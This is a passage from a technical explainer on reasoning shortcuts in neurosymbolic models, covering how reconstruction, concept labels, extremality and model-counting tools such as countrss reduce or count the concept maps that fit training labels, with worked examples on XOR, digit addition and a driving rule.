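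In Proposition 5, labelling a vector means annotating practically every image with that concept vector, because the loss averages over all of them. If only one photo of a pedestrian were annotated, a network could fit that photo and still predict a red light for every other pedestrian photo.

### Why reconstruction forbids merging but not permuting

A reconstruction penalty needs no annotations. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from the predicted concepts, and the penalty grows with the reconstruction error. Since concepts alone can't determine details such as weather or handwriting, the extractor also passes separate style variables to the decoder.

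Consider the map that reports a red light for every situation in which the car must stop. The decoder receives (1,0) whether the scene has a red light, a pedestrian, or both. Its probabilities for these three scenes must add up to 1, so it can't give probability 1 to the right scene every time. If the scenes are equally common, the best it can do is give each a probability of one third, which results in a loss of log 3, or about 1.1, on every such photo. The intended map has zero loss here, so the merging map is no longer optimal.

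Suppose the extractor swaps the two names, reporting pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The decoder trains together with the extractor and has no access to the English meaning of "red light", so it learns to draw a pedestrian when it receives (1,0), and the reconstruction is perfect. Reconstruction therefore requires different concept vectors to have different codes, but it doesn't matter which code each vector gets.

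This is the condition in Proposition 6. For maps that also preserve the labels, the first vector in class y has n_y possible destinations, the second has n_y − 1 because one is taken, and so on down to 1, which gives n_y! possibilities for the class. For three-bit XOR, the count falls from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. For digit addition, it falls from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹.

With full support and an unrestricted extractor, reconstruction alone never makes an ambiguous task unambiguous, because exchanging two members of the same class preserves the labels and loses no information.

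Lowering the count can raise the share of maps that are dangerous. In the driving task, reconstruction cuts the number of maps from 27 to 3! = 6. Of the 27, 15 miss a pedestrian in some situation and 8 are only overcautious. Reconstruction removes all 8 overcautious maps because they merge vectors, but 4 of the 6 remaining maps still miss a pedestrian in some situation. The share of maps that miss a pedestrian therefore rises from 56% to 67%.

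Unlike the other two, Proposition 6 also assumes that the extractor and the decoder keep concepts and style separate, so that the style variables carry no information about the concepts. Without this assumption, the extractor could output "red light" for a pedestrian and record the pedestrian in the style variables. The decoder would then recreate the photo perfectly, so merging the two concepts would not increase the reconstruction error.

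Reconstruction is more useful in combination with concept labels, because once all but one of the vectors in a class have labels, only one destination is left for the last. Here are the counts for three-bit XOR with the labelled vectors divided equally between the two classes:

| Labelled vectors | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
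| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

So with reconstruction, each class needs one fewer label. Three-bit XOR needs six labelled vectors instead of eight, and digit addition needs 81 instead of 98.

### The same additions with a per-part extractor

When separate networks read the three bits, the only shortcuts are the three maps that flip two bits. All three are one-to-one, so reconstruction removes none. A single labelled vector removes them all, because if (0,0,0) must map to itself, no network can flip its bit. Adding the majority task also leaves only the intended map, since flipping two bits turns (0,0,0) into a vector with a majority of ones.

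On MNIST-EvenOdd, a shared network starts with 36 maps, one for each combination of shifts in the even and odd chains. Marconato and colleagues annotate the digits 4 and 9 in their experiments. Each annotation fixes the shift of one chain, so only one map remains.

Reconstruction leaves four of the 36 maps, including one that maps both 0 and 8 to 4. This map remains because Proposition 6 compares whole concept vectors, and only those in the training support. The map sends 0 + 6 to 4 + 2 and 8 + 4 to 4 + 8, so the decoder can use the other digit to determine whether a 4 stands for a 0 or an 8. If the data contained all hundred pairs, the map would be ruled out because the decoder could not distinguish (0,0) from (8,8), which both become (4,4).

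### One labelled image per concept

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) proposes a design that needs only a handful of labelled images, which avoids the expense of annotating every image of a digit. An extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The prototype of a concept value is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability of each value for a new image depends on the squared distances between the image's embedding and the prototypes, and the value with the nearest prototype is the most probable. Training improves these classifications on the labelled images and enforces the rules on the unlabelled ones.

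Their count assumes separability, meaning that images with the same true concepts lie nearest to the same prototypes, and images with different true concepts lie nearest to different combinations of prototypes. The prototypes may still have the wrong names, so that every 4 lies nearest to the prototype for 9, for example. Formally, the map from true to predicted concept vectors is a bijection (it is one-to-one and reaches every vector).

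Let H_i be the set of values of concept i that have at least one labelled image. Proposition 5.1 in their paper then counts the maps that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g), and α(g)_i = g_i whenever g_i is in H_i,

for every g in the training support. (The printed formula has "and" in place of "whenever". Read literally, it requires g_i to equal every labelled value at once, which is impossible as soon as two values have labels.)

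Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that this matches the count for dense annotation, where every image of a labelled value has a label. Fewer labels are enough because separability extends a label from one image to all the others with the same concepts. If every value of every concept has a labelled image, the second condition alone forces α(g) = g on the support, so the count is one whatever the rules are.

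Separability also lowers the count before anyone labels anything, because a bijection can't merge concept vectors. Take MNIST-EvenOdd, for which Andolfi and Giunchiglia use one network for all digits:

| Condition, shared network | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Sums only | 36 |
| Sums, with every image of the digit 4 labelled | 6 |
| Sums and separability, no labels | 2 |
| Sums and separability, one labelled image of a 4 | 1 |

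The two maps in the third row are the intended map and one that shifts both chains by five, swapping even and odd digits. Separability alone therefore removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts, and one labelled image of any digit removes the last.

How much each constraint reduces the count depends on the task. For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor, separability alone leaves the same 576 maps as reconstruction. With separate networks, separability removes no maps because the flips are already one-to-one, so the concept labels have to rule out all the unwanted ones.

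A trained network may not satisfy the assumption. Nothing makes an untrained network place all the 4s near one prototype, and training on the rules alone can pull different digits together, as in the shortcuts that merge digits. Labelled images shape the embedding during training, so in practice they help create the separability that the proposition assumes.

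## Does a count of one rule out every other optimum?

The sum in Theorem 2 does not count a network that gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.4 of being a 9, or one that classifies upright 4s as 4 and slanted 4s as 9. So even when the count is one, there could in principle be many wrong optima. Whether there are depends on the inference layer and on the single-label assumption.

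### Every optimum is a mixture

Proposition 3 in the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues settles the question for probabilistic-logic models such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. It concerns mixtures of two extractors, where a mixture weights one extractor's prediction by λ and the other's by 1 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 1.

These models add up the probabilities in a label class, so if two extractors each give the correct label probability 1, their mixture gives it λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1. Any mixture of optima is therefore an optimum too. Two deterministic optima yield infinitely many others, one for each λ, as long as the model can express them. (The paper says this about two shortcuts, but the intended map and one shortcut are enough.)

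The converse is what makes the count useful. *Under the recoverability and single-label assumptions, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima.*

Any optimal model with an unrestricted extractor gives the correct label probability 1, so for each true vector g in the training support, it puts all its probability on vectors in the label class of g. If we draw one predicted vector at random for each g, using the model's probabilities, every draw is in the correct class, so the draws together form a map that preserves every training label. The model's average prediction for each g is the mixture of all the maps that could be drawn this way, weighted by their probabilities.

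If only one map preserves the labels, every draw must produce that map, so the model puts all its probability on it. A count of one therefore leaves exactly one optimum on the training support.

This covers the network that reads upright and slanted fours differently, because its average prediction for a 4 is spread over two digits.

The argument also applies to per-part extractors, with one draw for each digit instead of one for each pair. Suppose a shared network sometimes classifies a 4 as a 9. Some predictions for 4 + 4 will then be 13 or 18, so the label probability falls below 1.

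A shared network can still learn a shortcut if the handwriting reveals an image's position. For three-bit parity, a shared network has a count of one. But if the first bit is always written in thick pen and the other two in thin pen, the network can read the thick bit correctly and flip the thin ones. The two flips preserve the parity, so the network still predicts it correctly. The network has one set of weights but behaves like separate networks, for which the count is four.

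### The corners of a cube

With an unrestricted extractor, two-bit XOR has 16 deterministic optima. For the true vector (0,0), a prediction is optimal if it puts weight t on (0,0) and 1 − t on (1,1), for any t from 0 to 1. Each of the other three true vectors has its own free weight. The optimal average predictions therefore fill a four-dimensional cube, and the 16 deterministic maps are its corners.

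An equal mixture of the intended map and the map that flips both bits lies inside the cube. This model gives the correct XOR a probability of one, but gives each bit only a one-half probability of being 1. The uncertainty about the bits is useful because it shows the user that the labels don't determine them. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues describe methods that mix shortcuts so that the model is uncertain about the concepts they affect.

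### When the model predicts each concept independently

Models that use DeepProbLog or the semantic loss usually predict concepts independently, so the probability of a concept vector is the product of the probabilities of its individual concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that these models can't express every mixture of deterministic concept maps.

A model that treats the bits as independent can't express the equal mixture for XOR. If each bit is 1 with probability one half, all four vectors have probability one quarter, and the correct label gets only one half. No other value of t strictly between 0 and 1 works either, because if a bit can be either 0 or 1, the model gives some weight to two vectors that differ only in that bit, and these have different XORs. Every optimal prediction for an image therefore puts all its probability on one vector, and the same holds for parities of any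 length.

An unrestricted extractor still has infinitely many optima for XOR, because it can output (0,0) for some handwritings and (1,1) for others, and there are endless ways to divide the handwritings. A shared network that reads each bit separately has exactly two optima if the two images are independent draws. If it flips the bit for a fraction t of images, it gets a fraction 2t(1 − t) of the labels wrong, which is zero only when t is 0 or 1.

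So two deterministic optima don't always imply infinitely many others. Inferring uniqueness from a count of one is safer, because independence can only remove optima and the intended map can always be expressed.

The driving rule allows more optima. On a photo of a pedestrian under a green light, an unrestricted extractor can assign probability 1 to a red light and any probability to a pedestrian, and "stop" still gets probability 1. But it can't split its probability evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", because independence would then give "neither" a probability of one quarter.

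### Fuzzy logic breaks the mixing rule

Marconato and colleagues use the default "or" of logic tensor networks, a + b − ab, to show that a mixture of two optima need not be optimal. Take the predictions (1,0) and (0,1), which both make "A or B" completely true. Mixing them with weights λ and 1 − λ gives a = λ and b = 1 − λ, so the degree of truth is

λ + (1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ) = 1 − λ + λ².

This equals 1 only when λ is 0 or 1. At λ = ½ it is 0.75. The mixture never makes both concepts false, but the fuzzy formula uses only the two degrees, which don't show that one concept is true whenever the other is false.

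This failure only removes optima, so a count of one still rules out every other optimum. It might not if the inference layer gave a high score to a spread-out prediction that puts some weight on vectors with the wrong label.

### Extremality

Bortolotti and colleagues exclude such layers with a condition called extremality. Let c and c′ be two concept vectors whose most probable labels differ, and write β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) for the label probabilities when the extractor gives them weights λ and 1 − λ. Extremality requires, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

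max over y of β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max over y of β(c)_y , max over y of β(c′)_y ).

In words, splitting weight between two vectors with different labels always gives a label less probability than putting all the weight on the better vector for that label. Probabilistic logic satisfies this condition. If the extractor gives weight 0.4 to the digits 0 and 1 and weight 0.6 to the digits 0 and 2, the sum 1 gets probability 0.4 and the sum 2 gets 0.6. Putting all the weight on either pair would give that pair's sum probability 1.

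The overview's version of the identifiability theorem for fixed rules guarantees that every model with the best label likelihood has learned the intended concepts if there are no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality. The theorem needs the same assumptions about the data as Theorem 2.

The proof mixes the intended map with another map. This other map isn't an optimum, so it gives the wrong label for at least one vector in the training support. The two maps therefore give different labels on that vector, and by extremality, their mixture assigns every label a probability below 1.

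The strict inequality matters because any layer that gives each concept vector a definite label satisfies the version with ≤, since no probability exceeds 1. The February 2025 preprint by Bortolotti and colleagues prints ≤, but the proof uses <, as does the overview.

I also think the condition is slightly too weak, because it compares only two vectors at a time. Suppose three concept vectors have three different labels, and a layer behaves like probabilistic logic except near an even three-way split, where it outputs the first label with certainty. This layer meets the condition for every pair and the count is one, yet an extractor can predict the three-way split in place of the first vector and still reach the best likelihood. The example is artificial, but a cleaner condition would exclude it by allowing a label probability 1 only if every concept vector with positive weight has that label.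 Probabilistic logic meets this condition, and the random-draw argument then holds unchanged.

### Which layers qualify?

Contrary to the overview, extremality does not hold for every logic tensor network whose fuzzy operators come from t-norms and t-conorms (the counterparts of t-norms for "or"). The Łukasiewicz "or", min(1, a + b), is a standard t-conorm, and it can create a wrong optimum in a task with a count of one.

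Suppose a model must predict three labels from two concepts:

| True (A, B) | A or B | A or not B | B or not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rows of labels are all different, so only the intended deterministic map satisfies the knowledge base, even with an unrestricted extractor. If the extractor instead gives both concepts a degree of ½ whenever both are present, each of the three formulas adds ½ and ½. The Łukasiewicz "or" then makes all three completely true, so the loss is zero. The prediction is halfway between (0,0) and (1,1), which have different labels, so extremality fails.

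The default formula for "or", a + b − ab, gives only 0.75 here. It reaches 1 only if a or b is 1, and the matching "and", a × b, reaches 1 only if both are. If a rule built from these operators and "not" is completely true, it therefore stays completely true when intermediate degrees are rounded up or down, so a count of one still rules out every other optimum for such rules.

A concept bottleneck model learns its inference layer, which is typically a linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Such a layer doesn't satisfy extremality in general, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it does when its weights clearly favour one label for each concept vector. They also tested a model trained almost to the optimum on digit addition. Extremality held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels. In the other 5%, hedging raised the highest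 label probability by at most 0.0014.

### When the concepts leave the label open

Everything so far relies on the single-label assumption. Part (iii) of Proposition 3 warns that without it, optima can exist that are not mixtures of deterministic ones. A task with three concept vectors is enough to show this:

- c₁ always has label 0.
- c₂ always has label 1.
- c₃ has either label, each with probability one half.

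A deterministic map is optimal only if it sends each vector to one with the same label probabilities. The three vectors have different label probabilities, so the identity is the only optimal deterministic map and the count is one. But a model can predict c₁ and c₂ with probability one half each when the true vector is c₃. Each label then gets probability one half, which is correct for c₃, so this model is also optimal. Any prediction for c₃ that gives c₁ and c₂ equal weight and puts the rest on c₃ is optimal too.

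Each of the two maps in this mixture has a log-likelihood of minus infinity on its own. One always predicts c₁ in place of c₃, which gives probability 0 to a label that occurs half the time, and the other fails in the same way with c₂. The mixture avoids this only by splitting its probability between c₁ and c₂ on each image of c₃. A network that outputs c₁ for half the handwritten images of c₃ and c₂ for the rest has the same average prediction as the optimal mixture, but its log-likelihood is also minus infinity.

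The intended map can even stop being an optimum. When the rules allow several labels for a concept vector, the version of DeepProbLog in the 2023 paper divides the probability equally among them. For example, the one-directional driving rule allows either action on an empty road with a green light, so a model that correctly predicts such a road gives "stop" a probability of only 0.5. If drivers in the data stop on 70% of these roads, for reasons the concepts don't cover, the model can reach 0.7 only by assigning probability 0.4 to a red light or a pedestrian, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Training therefore favors assigning some probability to things that aren't there, and every definite prediction fits the data on these roads worse.

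### When the model learns the rules too

Some models learn the inference layer together with the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the count to this case by counting pairs. With β* for the correct rules, a pair of a concept map α and an inference layer β fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support.

Without given rules, the concepts have no fixed names, so a model that labels every 4 as "0" is not wrong if its rules treat "0" as meaning 4. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any pair of extractor and inference layer in which the extractor reorders the concepts or renames each concept's values, provided that the inference layer undoes the change. Every other pair that fits the data is a joint reasoning shortcut.

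For two bits, there are two orders and two ways to name the values of each bit, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 acceptable pairs. For XOR with an unrestricted extractor and full support, the pairs that fit the data depend on how many different concept vectors the extractor uses:

| Vectors used | Concept maps | Inference layers per map | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 | 2 | 96 |
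| 2 | 12 | 4 | 48 |

The total is 168 pairs, of which 160 are joint shortcuts. With the rule fixed, there were 15 shortcuts.

The number grows for two reasons. First, the extractor no longer has to match the label classes of a given rule, because the inference layer can learn to decode almost any output. A map only has to avoid merging vectors with different labels, so 84 maps qualify instead of 16. Second, the data do not determine the labels of vectors that the extractor never outputs, so with two possible labels, each unused vector doubles the number of inference layers that fit.

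Unused vectors dominate in larger tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd, with the same network reading both digits. Most of their figures are approximate:

| Digit values | Shortcuts, fixed rules | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
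| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(For four digit values, a shared network has 32 maps with fixed rules, which would give 31 shortcuts. The published figures fit a count that also lets the extractor exchange the two digits.)

The last column treats two layers as the same if they agree on every vector the extractor outputs. By that measure, learning the rules multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 for eight digit values, rather than by about 2 × 10¹⁵. The extra shortcuts differ only in their rules for vectors that the extractor never outputs in training, though those rules could matter if someone later edits the concepts by hand or reuses the rules with another extractor.

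Joint shortcuts can also give wrong labels on new data. In one of the paper's examples, the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can map each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct labels 0, 0 and 1 on the training pairs. On an even–odd pair, it gives −1, which isn't a label.

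Some tasks remain unambiguous even when the rules are learned. In digit addition with a shared network and all hundred digit pairs, the network can't give two digits i and j the same name, because i + i and j + j would then have to be equal. Each of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to name the digits has exactly one matching addition table, so every combination of naming and table that fits the data is acceptable. Bortolotti and colleagues show a trained model of this kind in which "0" stood for a 4, and its learned table gave 8 for "0" and "0".

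Fixing only the extractor or only the inference layer is not enough in general. If annotators label every concept in the training data, the extractor is correct on that data, but the inference layer can still be wrong on concept combinations missing from it. For example, if the XOR training data omits (1,1), the inference layer can assign either label to that vector. If the designers supply the rules instead, the ordinary shortcuts remain, and the concepts' names matter again. Swapping the two bits of an XOR is harmless when the concepts are anonymous, but it is a shortcut when one of them has the name "first" in the rules.

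## How is the count computed for tasks too large to enumerate?

The most direct way to count is to list every concept map and check each one against the training labels. With |C| concept vectors, an unrestricted extractor can produce |C|^|C| maps. Three-bit parity has about 17 million, which a laptop can check in seconds, but four-bit parity has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion maps per second.

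Often a formula gives the count without enumeration. If the extractor can map each concept vector independently of the others, the product formula needs only the sizes of the label classes, and a variant covers combinations missing from the training data. A per-part extractor can't do this, because the concept it assigns to a 4 affects every pair that contains a 4. For such extractors, algebra gave the counts for parity and addition, but each rule and each gap in the training data needed a separate argument.

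(The product formula is also easy to misprint. In their 2024 benchmark paper, Bortolotti and colleagues write it as a product over concept vectors instead of labels, which repeats each class's factor once for every member. For the driving rule, this would give 1 × 27³ = 19,683 surviving maps out of 256.)

### Writing a map as a logical formula

A more general method turns the task into a formula whose variables are each true or false, then counts the settings of those variables that make the formula true. This is called model counting, and programs for it have existed for decades.

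Take two-bit XOR with a shared network. Let a_vw be true if the network reads the bit v as w. The four variables a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁ form a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros and ones that describes the map. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| The network reads 0 as exactly one value | a₀₀ ∨ a₀₁ and ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₀₁ |
| The network reads 1 as exactly one value | a₁₀ ∨ a₁₁ and ¬a₁₀ ∨ ¬a₁₁ |
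| (0,1) and (1,0) keep the label 1 | ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₁₀ and ¬a₀₁ ∨ ¬a₁₁ |
| (0,0) and (1,1) keep the label 0 | nothing new |

The last row adds nothing because the label of (0,0) could change only if the network read the same bit in two ways, which the first row already rules out.

Four variables have 16 settings. The first two rows leave four of them, one for each function from a bit to a bit. In the third row, the first clause excludes the map that reads everything as 0, and the second excludes the map that reads everything as 1. Two settings remain:

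- a₀₀ and a₁₁ are true, which is the intended map.
- a₀₁ and a₁₀ are true, which is the map that flips both bits.

The same method works for MNIST-EvenOdd, with 100 variables, one for each combination of a digit and a possible reading. In the training sum 0 + 6 = 6, seven of the hundred possible pairs of readings add up to 6, so 93 clauses forbid the others. All eight sums together need 736 clauses, and another 460 ensure that each digit has exactly one reading, which is still a small formula for a modern solver.

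Other set-ups change only the variables or add clauses. Separate networks each have their own matrix of variables. An unrestricted extractor needs one variable for each pair of true and predicted concept vectors, so |C|² variables encode |C|^|C| possible maps. A concept label on the digit 4 adds the one-variable clause a₄₄.

A model counter saves time by splitting the formula. It fixes one variable, simplifies what is left and repeats. When the remainder splits into parts with no variables in common, it counts the solutions to each part and multiplies the counts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the even and odd digits never share a clause, so the counter can find six solutions for each group and multiply six by six to get 36.

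### countrss

Bortolotti and colleagues automated this approach in a program called countrss, which is part of their benchmark suite, rsbench. The suite contains arithmetic, logic and driving tasks that are prone to reasoning shortcuts, and stores each task's rules in a standard file format for logical formulas. The program takes the rules and the concept vectors in the training data as input. A designer can run it before training a network. It covers every task in the suite except BDD-OIA.

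Its encoding allows for extractors that confuse whole concepts as well as values. One matrix records which true concept each predicted concept depends on, and a second records how true values map to predicted values. In a task about coloured shapes, for example, the predicted shape might depend on the true colour, with "red" becoming "square".

The program has an exact mode and an approximate mode for harder tasks. The exact mode converts the formula into a decision diagram, a compact representation that lets a computer count the solutions by adding and multiplying. Approximate counters of the kind used in the other mode add random parity conditions, each removing about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 50 solutions remain after 20 such conditions, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million.

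Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate countrss on two three-bit tasks. The last column below gives the count when each concept has its own image and its own network, so the extractor can't reorder the concepts.

| Rule | Training data | Published count | Count with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all 8 vectors | 6 | 1 |
| XOR | all 8 vectors | 24 | 4 |
| AND | one example with label 1 | 48 | 8 |
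| AND | one example with label 0 | 336 | 56 |
| XOR | one example | 192 | 32 |

The published numbers include the intended map, although the paper describes them as counts of shortcuts. They also include every reordering of the three concepts, which multiplies each count by 3! = 6. For AND with full data, the published count of 6 consists of the intended map and five shortcuts that only permute the concepts, so AND is not ambiguous if the architecture already fixes their order.

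With a single training example, the published figures also include some maps more than once. A network that always outputs 1 behaves the same whichever bit it reads, but the encoding has a different matrix for each choice. The 48 solutions for AND describe only 34 different maps. A model counter counts settings of the variables, so its result equals the number of maps only if the encoding represents each map once.

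### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the task as a constraint satisfaction problem. For digits, each true digit is a variable whose value is the network's reading of it, and each training sum is a constraint. Their theory covers one-to-one maps, in which no two digits share a reading.

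Their first example has the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one maps satisfy both, because there are four ways to choose readings for 0 and 3 that add up to 3, and the two remaining digits can go either way round. Labelling the digit 1 leaves two maps. (The paper's introduction says four, but its appendix correctly finds two.)

The paper's discrimination property is the swap test from earlier, which is necessary for a unique solution but not sufficient. Suppose the only constraints are that the reading of 1 is one more than the reading of 0, and the reading of 2 is one more than the reading of 1, both modulo 3. The readings of 0, 1 and 2 can then be (0,1,2), (1,2,0) or (2,0,1). Any two of these differ in all three places, but a swap changes only two, so the test doesn't detect that there is more than one solution.

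A reliable check has to search for other solutions. Takemura and colleagues do this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every solution to a set of rules. They first confirm that the intended map satisfies the constraints, which catches mistakes in the rules. They then exclude the intended map and search for others. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the maps searched.

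They ran the procedure on versions of eight rsbench tasks and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions. The counts exclude the intended map:

| Task | Variables | Shortcuts, all maps | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
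| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic traffic scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Every search took about half a second or less. The search for MNIST-EvenOdd found 35 shortcuts, which confirms the corrected count of 36 maps rather than the published 49.

The last column can be falsely reassuring. MNIST-Half, which appeared earlier as MN-H, has no one-to-one shortcuts, but it has two shortcuts that read different digits as the same digit and still get every training sum right. The paper correctly argues that considering only one-to-one maps loses nothing when the intended map is the only valid map of any kind, but a search of only those maps can't establish that it is. The zero is informative only if something else, such as reconstruction with all the digit pairs in the data, prevents the network from merging digits.

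The figures for the last four tasks are weak evidence about the original datasets, because Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data with two to eight handmade examples. For Kandinsky, they also reduced the number of concepts from 18 to 8. Adding examples can only remove maps, so the full BDD-OIA data could leave far fewer than 10,000.

countrss adds a condition for every concept vector in the training support, so only a few examples were used. The full Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, concept vectors.

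The experiments also tested the greedy repair algorithm, which finds a shortcut, fixes one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and searches again. MNIST-EvenOdd needed two fixed digits, one for each chain. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its outputs fixed and Kandinsky needed all 8, which amounted to full concept supervision.

The paper reports that greedy repair did not succeed within 100 rounds for CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA, and links the SDD-OIA failure to the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. This explanation doesn't fit the algorithm as printed. Each round fixes an output that was still free, so only the intended map can remain after 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA. Although the smallest repair is hard to find, fixing every output always works.

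### How hard is counting in the worst case?

Takemura and colleagues prove that counting shortcuts is #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems in which a computer can check each solution quickly. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

Counting shortcuts is in #P because checking one map against the constraints is quick. The proof shows that it is among the hardest problems in #P by converting any logical formula into a task with as many shortcuts as the formula has solutions.

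The formula "x₁ or x₂" can be extended with a variable y that must be false. Each of the three variables gets two outputs, which must be named "true" and "false" in one order or the other, so each map corresponds to a choice of true or false for every variable. The intended map makes all three true. The constraints accept a map if it is the intended one or if its choices satisfy the extended formula. The intended map never satisfies that formula, because it makes y true, so each of the formula's three solutions gives exactly one shortcut. Without y, the intended map would be one of the solutions, and the shortcut count would be one too low.

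A small training set doesn't guarantee that the count is easy to compute. A single training example can impose all these constraints if each of its parts shows a different value and the rule gives the label 1 to exactly the accepted vectors.

The same construction shows that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut is quick to check, but proving that none exists may require searching an enormous number of maps. These are worst-case results. The rule in the proof refers to its own intended map, unlike traffic laws, and the solver took a fraction of a second on arithmetic tasks with ten digits.

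### When is the solution unique?

He and Li derive a similar constraint problem from learning theory. They assume that the extractor gives two images the same prediction exactly when the images show the same concept. The images then form clusters, and learning only requires assigning a concept to each cluster. The constraint problem has one variable for each cluster and one constraint for each training example.

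By their theorem, the task is learnable exactly when this problem has a unique solution. In that case, more than (1/κ) × log(|B|/ε) examples are enough to keep the concept error at or below ε, where |B| is the number of possible concept vectors and κ is a lower bound on the probability of each. For digit addition with equally common pairs and ε = 0.01, this is about 920 examples, enough for every pair to appear with high probability. "First bit and not second bit" is learnable here because every concept vector has probability at least κ. It fails the condition of Wang and colleagues because their theorem allows combinations to be absent.

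When there are several solutions, He and Li count the concept values on which the solutions disagree. For the sum of two digits modulo 9, the only alternative to the intended map swaps 0 and 9. The two maps disagree on 2 of the 10 digits, so He and Li bound the average concept error by 20%. The bound assumes all digits are equally common. If half of the images showed a 0 or a 9, the swapped map would have a concept error of 50%.

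Two tasks that are unlearnable separately can be learnable together. The sum modulo 3 and the sum modulo 4 jointly determine the sum modulo 12, and only the intended map preserves that. The sums modulo 2 and modulo 3 determine only the sum modulo 6, so a map can swap digits that are six apart: 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8, and 3 with 9. This leaves 2⁴ = 16 one-to-one maps, all of which map 4 and 5 correctly.

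If the network may merge digits, however, the number of maps rises to 320, and no digit is guaranteed to be mapped correctly. Some of the additional maps shift every digit by three, modulo 6, so a 4 becomes a 1 or a 7. He and Li's criterion therefore depends on both the clusters and the rules.

### How many, or whether any?

Someone about to train a model first needs to know whether any shortcut exists. The labels determine the concepts if there are no shortcuts, but a single shortcut is enough to leave the concepts undetermined.

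Checking whether an unintended map also satisfies the knowledge base takes one extra clause that excludes the intended map. For two-bit XOR, the clause is ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₁₁, and the solver returns the map that flips both bits. The search can stop at the first solution, which also shows the designer a specific mistake to look for.

A designer can then check for the mistakes that matter. For the ambulance, an extra clause can also test whether some valid map misses a pedestrian. For digits, ten such searches show which digits a valid map could misread.

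These searches don't need all the training data at once. If a few training vectors rule out every map except the intended one, adding the rest can't introduce a shortcut. If the solver finds another map, the designer checks it against the remaining vectors. If the map passes, it is a real shortcut. If it fails, the designer adds a vector on which it fails and searches again.

The full count is more useful for planning how to handle an ambiguous task. Takemura and colleagues show that if any of N one-to-one maps could be the right one, and each concept label has r possible values, identifying the right map takes at least log_r N labels in the worst case. The same argument applies to maps that merge digits. A digit label has only ten possible values, so one label isn't enough to distinguish all 36 maps for MNIST-EvenOdd. Two are enough if one is for an even digit and the other for an odd digit.

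## Do trained networks learn the maps that the count allows?

The count treats all surviving maps alike, but training may favour some of them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three-bit XOR and on the addition of two handwritten digits, with training data that contained every combination of concepts. For each of the three model families, they trained networks from different random starting points until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then checked how many of these near-optimal models had learned a shortcut:

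| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR, whole input at once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition, whole input at once | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each part separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figure of 82.9% can't come from exactly 30 models, since 25 out of 30 is 83.3%. It would fit 29 out of 35.)

The last row agrees with the count, which is one for both tasks when the parts share a network. With separate networks, XOR would still have three shortcuts, and 30 models would be very unlikely to all avoid them by luck.

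### Comparison with a random draw

If training picked one of the 65,536 maps for XOR at random, it would find the intended one about once in 65,536 runs, so shortcuts in all 90 models are no surprise. But 90 models are too few to establish such a low rate. Even if training found the intended map once in a hundred runs, there would be a 40% chance that all 90 models would miss it.

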